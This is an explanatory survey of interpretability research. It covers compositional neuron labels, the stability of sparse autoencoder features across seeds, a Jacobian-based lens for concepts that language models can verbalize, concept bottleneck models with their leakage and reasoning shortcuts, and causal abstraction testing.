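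In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended this to logical combinations of concepts. In the example, suppose 60 of the photographs with water also show a boat, and the unit is active for only 2 of those. "Water and not boat" then covers 100 photographs, 78 of which activate the unit, so its score is 78/(100 + 100 − 78) = 0.64. Their program scores single concepts, keeps the best few, extends each with "and", "or" or "and not", and repeats. It doesn't try every formula, so it may miss the best one.

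The formulas can be tested by using them to predict how a network will behave. Mu and Andreas used them to work out which objects to paste into a picture to make a network misclassify it in a predictable way. However, a long formula joined by "or" may list unrelated things that activate the unit, and so describe the unit accurately without identifying one concept that a person would recognise.

A class hierarchy helps in choosing how general a unit's label should be. Suppose a unit is active for canaries, sparrows and finches but not for ducks or penguins. The label "canary" would be too narrow and "bird" too broad. A program can search the hierarchy for a class that covers the photographs that activate the unit and excludes the ones that don't, and it would find "songbird". Abhilekha Dalal and colleagues did this in 2023 with a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia,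 then checked the proposed labels on new images. Because the hierarchy records how classes are related, a program can also conclude that a "songbird" unit is a kind of "bird" unit. Mistakes and omissions in the hierarchy carry over into the labels.

### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder begins training with random numbers, which depend on a starting value called a seed. Autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn substantially different features. If they recovered the network's real features, the seed shouldn't matter this much.

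Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of some feature in the other run was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly all the other runs, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

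Unstable features, which appeared in 5% of runs or fewer, mattered much less to the model than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed each kind from the reconstruction in separate tests, taking out four times as many unstable features because they are active less often. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic labels for unstable features, but in only 11.3% of those for stable ones. Labels for stable features more often described phrases and broader meanings.

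As a group, the unstable features occupied similar regions of the activation space in each run, so they were not simply noise. In three dimensions, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). No direction in the first set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the second, so none would count as a match, but both sets span the same space. In such a case, the region may be real even though the individual features, and any labels attached to them, depend on the seed.

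This is a good reply to the claim that seeds make autoencoders useless, but it may not apply to every autoencoder. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could be, and almost none when 256 could be. The result also depends on how researchers count shared features. A feature's encoder determines when it is active, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore also reports a stricter measure, which counts a feature as shared only if both match.

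Several groups are trying to make features more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new autoencoder from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one. *Aligned Training* (2026) changes the training procedure instead. It warns that the stability of an earlier remedy came from starting every run with the same initial values, so the runs could agree even if they hadn't learned the same thing from the data.

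### Do trained features beat random ones?

Reproducible features could still be the wrong ones, and nobody knows the right ones for a real network. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and produced each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations.

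In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Each of the four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, which researchers might take as a sign of success. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

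Korznikov and colleagues used real language models to compare normal autoencoders with versions that could learn much less. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder directions fixed. A third, which they call soft-frozen, could adjust its decoder directions but had to keep each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

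One test measured how precisely researchers could edit facts using each version. For example, they might replace feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs French as its language. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others.

| Version of the autoencoder | Share of variance explained (JumpReLU type) | Editing score (BatchTopK type) |
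|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also came close on automatic labels, averaging 0.88 against 0.90. In another test, which uses one feature to detect a concept such as positive sentiment, even a version with fully frozen decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

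The name "random" is slightly misleading for the baseline that did best, because it still had a good deal of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. The baseline's encoder was also free to learn when each feature should be active, which is what the labels describe. The versions with completely frozen parts were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so the results don't show that training achieves nothing.

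A high label score is weak evidence that a feature is meaningful. About 30% of the features with frozen encoders scored above 0.7, even though random directions largely determined when they were active. Gerasimov and colleagues mention a more extreme case from 2025, in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights still produced features with plausible labels.

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not rejecting the method. Defenders can also point to the features that reappear across training runs with different random seeds. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7, so a feature that appears in nearly every run must reflect something other than its random starting point.

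The two findings may be compatible. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that decoder directions often stayed near their starting points during training, which would make them differ between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues studied a different model and used a TopK autoencoder with fewer active features. A researcher with a new autoencoder can check which case applies by training it more than once and comparing it with a frozen version. An intervention is still needed to show that the model uses a feature, because neither check shows this.

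### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

A newer method starts from the words a language model can produce. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They use it to look for directions that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

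They nudge the activations at one layer, in effect, and calculate how the nudge changes the final layer at the same position and all later ones. For small changes, a table of derivatives called a Jacobian matrix describes this relationship. They average the matrices over many positions in a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The average matters because a direction might lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Multiplying J by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns final activations into scores for words, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. To read a set of activations, the researchers rank the tokens by their scores. TCAV also uses derivatives, but it needs examples of each concept, while the J-lens gets its concepts from the vocabulary.

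The lens can reveal words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers contained "spider". To test whether the model used this concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. As a simplified example, suppose the directions are perpendicular and the activations are (5, 1, 2), with 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant". The swap produces (1, 5, 2) and leaves everything else unchanged.

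They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap might have worked only because "spider" contained some of the answer "8", so they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

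These word directions never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but they seem to have a disproportionate effect on reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues used ordinary examples to find a direction for each intermediate concept, then split it into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically explained 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-lens directions in later layers.

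One experiment shows the difference between a concept being present in a model and the model using it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, followed by several tasks. The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in each kind of task, and the researchers swapped it for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
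| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches language | Yes | Yes |

The concept was present in every case, but the model relied on this representation of it only for some tasks. Results for eight passages followed the same pattern.

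A model may also use a concept that doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right point, although the lens showed no numbers and swapping the counts had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear in the lens, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model must have tracked the line length in the first case too, but in a form the lens didn't detect.

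Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace. In the neuroscience theory of that name, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences, and the results about concepts don't depend on the comparison.

The method's main limitation is its vocabulary. It has a direction for each token, so "prompt injection" (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model) can appear only as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear clearly. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate. In roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly unreadable, and even in later layers it sometimes produces words the researchers can't interpret. Swaps also often fail. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, they produced the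 expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present before the swap.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that his team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He finds the evidence for intermediate concepts convincing but is less sure about some finer details. In some of the prompts he examined, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the steps may not always be clearly separate.

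*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the method to compare language and vision models and reports that their word directions agree approximately after one set is rotated to fit the other. This is further evidence that models converge to some extent, though it concerns only concepts that have words.

Nanda considers the J-lens about as useful as sparse autoencoders, which he calls useful but limited and flawed. The lens takes less compute and is easier to use, but he expects autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones. He would use the lens mainly to suggest explanations for a model's behaviour and would want other evidence before accepting them. For example, when a model received suspicious search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection". He says he wouldn't have thought of the explanation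 these words suggest on first reading the text, but he also expects the lens to raise many false alarms.

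## Can a model be made to decide through human concepts?

A researcher who searches a trained network for the concept "red wings" may find no direction that represents it, or may find one that the network doesn't use. Developers can avoid this search with a concept bottleneck, which makes every decision pass through concepts chosen before training.

### From photograph to concepts to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this older idea its current form. Their model is

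ŷ = f(g(x))

The network g turns a photograph x into a list of scores ĉ, one for each concept. The second part, f, predicts the species ŷ from those scores alone.

As an example, take the breeding males of three North American birds and a list of only two concepts:

| | Red wings | Crest |
|---|---|---|
| Northern cardinal | 1 | 1 |
| Summer tanager | 1 | 0 |
| Scarlet tanager | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a photograph shows a summer tanager in deep shade. The network gives "red wings" a score of 0.2 and "crest" a score of 0.1, so f predicts a scarlet tanager, which has black wings. A birdwatcher who can see that the wings are red, even without recognising the species, changes the 0.2 to 1. Then f recalculates and predicts a summer tanager.

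Training combines two kinds of loss:

L = L_species + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

With the usual logarithmic loss, a score of 0.2 for a concept that is present gives a loss of −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Koh and colleagues multiplied the concept loss by λ = 0.01 for birds, so this mistake adds only 0.016 to the total loss. Giving the right species a probability of 50% adds 0.69.

They compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from its scores. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising L, so the species loss can also change the concepts. The error rates on the CUB bird photographs were:

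| Training | Wrong species | Wrong concept values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, with probes for the concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The joint model was nearly as accurate as the ordinary network, and its concept scores were much more accurate than those from probes. The bottleneck models also made fewer errors when backgrounds were misleading. When each species had its own kind of background in training and a different one in the test, the ordinary network got the species wrong 63% of the time and the bottleneck models 48 to 50%. A concept such as "red wings" applies to several species, so it appears against several backgrounds during training.

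Correcting the model's concepts also improved its predictions. In a second task, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale. Filling in the true values of two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. For birds, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of attributes. In these tests, a program rather than a person supplied the correct values, so the results assume an expert who never makes a mistake.

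Independent models gained the most from corrections because their f was trained on true values. But for a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, replacing the scores with the true values made predictions slightly worse.

### When a score carries more than its name

A true value can worsen a prediction if the score has come to mean something else. Suppose the developers of the bird model leave "crest" off the list. Cardinals and summer tanagers now have the same value for the only remaining concept, so a bottleneck should be unable to tell them apart. But joint training can produce a network that scores "red wings" at 0.81 for cardinals and 0.74 for summer tanagers. Both scores count as "red wings", so the concept accuracy is perfect. If f calculates the log-odds of cardinal against summer tanager as

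100 × (score − 0.775)

it gives cardinals a 97% probability of being cardinals and summer tanagers only 3%.

A birdwatcher looks at a summer tanager, sees that its wings are certainly red, and corrects 0.74 to 1. The log-odds rise to 22.5, and the model, which had identified the bird correctly, now classifies it as a cardinal with near certainty.

This is called leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measure it by comparing how much information the predicted concept and the true concept carry about the label. In the example, the true value is 1 for both species, so it gives no information about which one the bird is. The predicted score gives one full bit if the two species are equally common. A score can also leak information about other concepts, as 0.81 does about the crest.

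Parisini and colleagues describe a more worrying medical version, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, the model may learn to encode that information in its score for grade. When a doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation then changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

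People can't detect leakage from accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it classify a person as male. Leakage measures can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck had a concepts-to-label leakage score of 0.052, while another design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

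The simplest remedy for leakage is to round the scores. Both 0.81 and 0.74 become 1, so f can no longer distinguish the two species. Parisini and colleagues define a model with rounded scores and independently trained parts as free of leakage.

However, rounding has little effect on CUB. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* trained a simple classifier to predict the species from a joint model's concept scores. It was right for 69.0% of photographs with the original scores and 68.5% with rounded ones. All photographs of a species share the same labels, so a network that recognises a cardinal by its head can output all the cardinal's labels, including those for a tail that the photograph doesn't show. Together, these labels still identify the species after rounding.

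The audit also estimated how accurate a model could be if it used only the concepts that people saw in each photograph. Classifiers that received these annotations directly were at most 37.5% accurate at identifying species, while widely used bottlenecks exceed 70%. A model that relied on the concepts could score higher than 37.5%, because only one online worker annotated each photograph, sometimes making mistakes, and yes-or-no labels can't record details such as a shade of red. But the gap is too large to credit the bottlenecks' accuracy to the concepts without further evidence.

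Limiting what each concept score depends on can reduce the gap. In the audit, the species accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43% when each score was calculated from a patch 33 pixels wide instead of the whole bird. Concept accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.4%. Adding joint training raised the recoverable species accuracy to 55% but reduced concept accuracy to 70.6%.

Even then, the patches were often in the wrong place. The strongest response was near the correct part 80% of the time for head concepts but only 18% of the time for body concepts. The network often used the head as evidence for the wings and tail, because the head identifies the species. Training on each photograph's separate annotations raised the body figure to 46%, which suggests that better labels matter at least as much as a better architecture. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had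 already reported that learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A model can also get every label right while its concepts are wrong, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. They have mostly studied it in systems where people write the rule that turns concepts into labels and a network learns the concepts from the labels alone.

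Suppose a bird is "two-tone" if exactly one of "red wings" and "red body" is true. The training photographs show scarlet tanagers, which are two-tone, and summer tanagers, which aren't.

| | True values (wings, body) | Other values that give the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet tanager | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Summer tanager | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The network can choose either pair of values for each species, which makes four possible assignments. All four produce perfect labels, but three of them are wrong about at least one species. One describes the scarlet tanager as a bird with red wings and no red on its body. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) writes the general condition as

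β(α(c)) = β(c)

where c is the true set of concept values, α changes them, and β is the rule. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), labels alone can identify the concepts only if each label follows from exactly one combination of values, which is rare in such tasks. For example, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes a task with three yes-or-no concepts whose label is whether the number of "yes" values is odd. Each label follows from four combinations.

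The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. Labelling one photograph of each tanager with its true concept values would exclude all three wrong assignments. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses this idea to recognise digits, with one labelled image of each digit as an anchor. The method depends on other images resembling the anchor. A female summer tanager is yellowish, so a photograph of a male would be a poor anchor for photographs of females.

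Another proposal is to make the network rebuild the photograph from its concepts. This can rule out assignments that give different birds the same values, but it can't rule out all shortcuts. In the example, the values (1, 0) identify a scarlet tanager just as well as (0, 1).

If the labels can't show which reading is right, the model could at least be uncertain, giving the scarlet tanager a 50% chance of being (0, 1) and a 50% chance of being (1, 0). Many models can't do this because they give each concept a separate probability. Two independent probabilities of 50% would give each of the four combinations a 25% chance, and two of those combinations produce the wrong label. Training therefore pushes the model towards one reading, even without evidence for it. Researchers have tried to fix this by combining several deliberately different models, or by using one model that assigns probabilities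 to whole combinations. These methods can show users that a concept is unreliable, but they don't identify the correct reading.

In ordinary bottlenecks, people label every concept, which makes shortcuts much less likely. The risk grows when developers use fewer labels to save money. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models that must learn both the concepts and the rule. They found that existing methods, even with several remedies combined, often failed to meet the conditions for recovering both.

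### A missing concept that distorts the others

Leakage often starts when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it did when the developers left out "crest". In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained bottlenecks on CUB with fewer and fewer concepts. Accuracy fell most in the designs that limit leakage, because the other designs could still pass on the missing information.

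A missing concept can also make the known ones seem to contradict each other. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, explain this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to rise when the other falls. But diving into the ocean reduces both distances, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

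For three concepts, the test uses the signs of their relationships. Two known concepts and a hidden one are "frustrated" if

sign(known 1, known 2) ≠ sign(known 1, hidden) × sign(known 2, hidden)

The two distances are negatively related to each other. Greater depth reduces both, so each is also negatively related to depth. The product of two negatives is positive, which conflicts with the negative relationship between the distances.

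To apply the test to a model, Parisini and colleagues take the known concepts' directions from a bottleneck and candidate hidden ones from a sparse autoencoder. They then need a way to measure similarity. The ordinary cosine treats all differences between directions as equally important, including those that don't affect the task. They therefore train a separate black-box classifier and define the product of two directions u and v as

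⟨u, v⟩ = average of p(1 − p)(g·u)(g·v)

p is the classifier's predicted probability for an example, and g is the gradient of its log-odds, which shows how the prediction responds to each activation. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The average includes only examples near the decision boundary. Dividing by the lengths of u and v, measured in the same way, gives a similarity between −1 and 1.

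The choice of similarity measure can change whether two directions have a positive or negative similarity. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, but if the task depends only on the first number, their task-weighted similarity is 1.

For each pair of known concepts, the frustration score finds the hidden direction that breaks the sign rule most strongly. The researchers tested it on simulated signals that encoded a treasure's position, using the task of deciding whether the treasure lay within a certain distance. Depth affects both known distances on a round Earth but neither on a flat Earth. Over 50 simulations of each, the task-weighted score was significantly higher for the round Earth (p = 0.0054), while a score based on ordinary geometry didn't differ significantly between the two (p = 0.118).

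In another 600 simulated datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of bottleneck models but not of black-box models, so it hadn't made the task itself harder.

Parisini and colleagues also tested two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, where positive and negative sentiment are negatively related to each other but both are positively related to the intensity of the sentiment. The second was telling gulls from terns in CUB, where white upperparts go with a gull-like shape, and a solid wing pattern goes with white upperparts but not with a gull-like shape. In both tasks, a bottleneck with only the first two concepts had a higher frustration score than one that also included the third (p = 0.0488 each). Ordinary geometry again showed no difference between the two bottlenecks.

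The results on real data are weaker than those on simulated data. Each comes from ten rounds of cross-validation, whose training data overlap, and only just passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The researchers also knew the third concept in advance, so the experiments show that adding it reduces frustration, but not that the method can find a concept nobody suspected. If g were the same for every example, all similarities would be 1 or −1 and the signs could never conflict. The score therefore depends on how the classifier's gradient varies between examples, and a different classifier might give a different result. The score seems most useful as a warning that a list of concepts may be incomplete.

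### Concept lists and captions written by models

Experts are expensive, so many developers now ask a language model which features distinguish the classes. A second model, such as CLIP, which matches images with text, then scores each feature in each image. This lets developers build a bottleneck cheaply for almost any set of classes.

The language model usually receives only the class names, so it lists what people write about a bird rather than what the photographs show. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reports lists that include where a bird breeds, what it eats and which species it is related to. A photograph can't confirm any of these. A score for "breeds in Mexico" can only come from recognising the species or its surroundings, so including such concepts makes leakage more likely.

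Such lists can still help repair a model. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked for classes that an existing image network often confused. They trained a bottleneck with ChatGPT-written concepts to imitate the network on those classes, removed the concepts that contributed most to errors, then trained the network to follow the corrected bottleneck. The largest gain in accuracy was 2.64%. But an automatic procedure chose which concepts to remove, so the gain doesn't show that a person understood the mistake.

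Cagliyan and colleagues use captions instead of a list of concepts. A multimodal model writes five captions for each photograph, and a program replaces any species or group names with a general term such as "the object". A separate text classifier then predicts the species from the captions alone. On CUB it was right for 76.9% of photographs, compared with 84 to 87% for the most accurate image-based bottlenecks. The gap was wider on flowers, at 84% compared with 99%.

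To test whether people could correct the model, the researchers took photographs from the 20 bird species it misclassified most and added a phrase typical of the true species to each caption. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. Because the phrase was chosen based on the species rather than the photograph, the test was closer to giving the model a hint than to correcting a mistaken description.

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design "leakage-free" by construction because the classifier never receives the image and training can't change the captions. This removes the pressure that produces leakage in joint training. But the caption writer may recognise a bird and describe it from memory, or consistently write "bright red" for cardinals and "vivid red" for summer tanagers. The classifier could learn from that difference in wording, just as it could from the difference between 0.81 and 0.74.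 A reader would then see every word the classifier used but not know why it gave its answer.

### Do side channels defeat the purpose?

If the list is incomplete, developers can add a side channel that passes information from the image directly to f. The model then predicts the species from both the concepts and unnamed numbers. The side channel can restore much of the lost accuracy, but Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that it prevents clean corrections. If a birdwatcher tells the model that a bird's wings are black, the side channel may still indicate that they are red.

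*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem precise by requiring that, once someone knows the concepts, the rest of the input adds no information about the prediction. A side channel that affects the answer breaks this condition.

Concept embedding models also let information beyond the concept scores affect the prediction, but less visibly. They give each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", blend them according to the concept's score, and pass the blend to f. These vectors can carry much more information than the score. In the CUB audit, such a model identified 76.9% of species, while a classifier that received only its concept scores identified 69.7%. With separate labels for each photograph, the gap was wider, at 67.5% against 52.2%. When the researchers blurred the body part that a concept described,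 the concept's score fell by only 0.03 on average, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, with little in the scores to explain why.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work that introduced these models, argues that some leakage is benign. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck may be too inaccurate to use. He proposes training models to predict well when people supply the true value of every concept, so that corrections still help. This answers the objection about corrections, and it would penalize the 0.81 and 0.74 scheme, which fails as soon as someone enters a 1.

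His reply to the other objection is less convincing. He points out that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions, even without leakage. But if the list doesn't distinguish a cardinal from a summer tanager, a strict bottleneck has to guess between them, and a birdwatcher can see why from the list. A model with a side channel gives the right answer, but nobody can see what information it used to tell the two birds apart.

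Developers can at least measure how often this happens. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes running a model with and without its side channel and counting how often the prediction stays the same. If the prediction stays the same for 90% of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs, the chance that the true rate differs from 90% by two percentage points or more is below 0.1%.

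Whether a side channel defeats the purpose depends on what people want from the concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) still counts models with side channels as interpretable by design, because changing a concept can change the output, but says that these models give up some fidelity for capability. That tradeoff may suit a birdwatcher who mainly wants to correct mistakes, but it is a poor one for a patient or defendant who is entitled to the reason for a decision. A system could run versions with and without the side channel on each case and tell the user when they disagree. Agreement would show that the concept scores were enough to produce the answer, though the scores might still contain leaked information.

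## What theories let people describe what a network computes?

In a network with a concept bottleneck, a few of the numbers have names, but the computation that produces them is as obscure as in any other network. To describe that computation, people need terms for what its numbers represent and what the network does with them.

### Meaning and operations

Psychologists once faced a similar problem with the human mind. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* recounts that most academic psychologists in the 1950s were behaviourists, who explained behaviour as responses to stimuli and saw no need to discuss what happened in between. Behaviourism couldn't account for how people learn language, solve problems or hold things in working memory, so in the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and the processes that operate on them. The paper compares saliency maps to behaviourism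 because the maps relate a network's inputs to its outputs.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can describe a system that processes information. For a system that adds three numbers, they are:

- **Computational theory**, the system's goal, which is to turn x, y and z into x + y + z.
- **Representation and algorithm**, how the system encodes the numbers and what steps it follows. It might compute S = x + y and then S + z.
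- **Implementation**, the physical parts or software that carry out the steps, such as beads on an abacus or transistors.

Semantic interpretation describes what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation describes what operations it performs. Both belong to the middle level. Without them, a researcher can only say that the network's representations are its activations and its algorithm is whatever its layers calculate, which is true of every network.

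Knowing which quantities a network represents isn't enough to know how it computes with them. Two networks might both represent x, y and z, while one adds x and y first and the other adds y and z first. A probe that finds all three numbers in both networks doesn't show this difference.

### What counts as a representation

Researchers use the word "representation" for different things. In *Use and usability* (2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues ask four questions about an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format the rest of the system could use, and whether the system actually uses it.

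Information can be present in the nervous system without being useful for a task or easy to read. A rat's brain may carry details about the texture of a maze's walls that don't help the rat find food. The signals leaving a person's retina contain useful information about which object the person is looking at, but the brain must process them much further before it can easily read that information.

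Baker and colleagues use these questions to define three levels. For the bird network and the water in the background, they would look like this:

| Level | A state represents water if | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | it varies with whether there is water | a statistical dependence |
| Usable | the information also suits the network's goals, its later layers, or both | a linear probe |
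| Used | it affects later layers or the output | an intervention |

Each level suits different research, so Baker and colleagues don't rank them. At the level of information, for example, it is hard to say what a network's layers achieve, since processing a photograph can never add information about it. At the level of usability, the layers achieve something by putting the information into a form from which a simple reader can extract it.

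The levels also differ in what counts as a mistake. Suppose a state is active for faces and for electrical sockets that look like faces. In terms of information alone, the state correctly indicates "a face or a socket". It misrepresents the socket only if the system's task is to recognise people.

Many findings in interpretability concern usable information, even when researchers describe them in stronger terms. Linear probes and comparisons between a network's pattern of similarities and people's both test for usable information. Madsen and colleagues' definition requires that a concept help produce the output, and this requirement belongs to the level of use.

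The content of a representation can remain unclear even when we know what triggers it and what it is used for. Neuroscientists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and helps the frog catch prey, but they still debate what exactly it represents and in what format. Predicting the precise effect of an intervention is more informative than showing that it has some effect.

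### Testing a program against a network

Causal abstraction is a framework for making such predictions. A researcher writes a readable program as a hypothesis about the network, then checks whether the program and the network respond the same way to matching interventions. Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the proposed program computes S = x + y and then S + z. The network's ordinary outputs can't confirm this program, because a network that added y and z first would give the same answers.

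The researcher therefore picks the part of the network that might hold S and swaps its value between two inputs:

1. Run the network on the base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on the source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the part thought to hold S, which should now stand for 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, replace that part with the recorded value, and let the remaining layers finish.

The same swap in the program gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the later layers ignore this part, while 15 would suggest that the part also carries information about z.

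One swap isn't enough to show that the part holds x + y. If it held y + z instead, its source value would be 11, and adding the base value of x would also give 12. The source input (4, 5, 10) separates the two hypotheses, because the output should still be 12 if the part holds x + y but should be 16 if it holds y + z.

Researchers therefore test many pairs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which reports that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, defines the usual measure:

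interchange intervention accuracy = (pairs for which the network matches the program after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

If the outputs match for 940 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 94%. The choice of pairs affects what this number means. When both inputs have the same value of S, the swap should change nothing, so swapping a part that the network ignores would also produce a match.

A variable such as S may also be spread over several activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, 2S − z and S + 2z, and the network's output is 0.2 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. The base input gives (3, 9) and the source gives (12, 21). Copying only the 12 into the base gives an output of 7.8, and copying only the 21 gives 13.2. But S lies along the direction (2, 1). Changing the base activations only along that direction, until their component along it matches the source's, gives (15, 15)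 and an output of 12.

Distributed alignment search is a method for finding such directions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it as learning a rotation of the activations, so that researchers can swap values along the rotated axes instead of swapping individual activations. Training leaves the network fixed and adjusts the rotation to make the swaps produce the outputs the program predicts.

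### What a successful test proves

High accuracy on varied pairs is good evidence that the later layers use the chosen part as the program uses S, at least for inputs like those tested. But the swaps give little evidence about how the earlier layers compute S. Those layers might add x and y, or they might have memorised the sum for every pair of small numbers.

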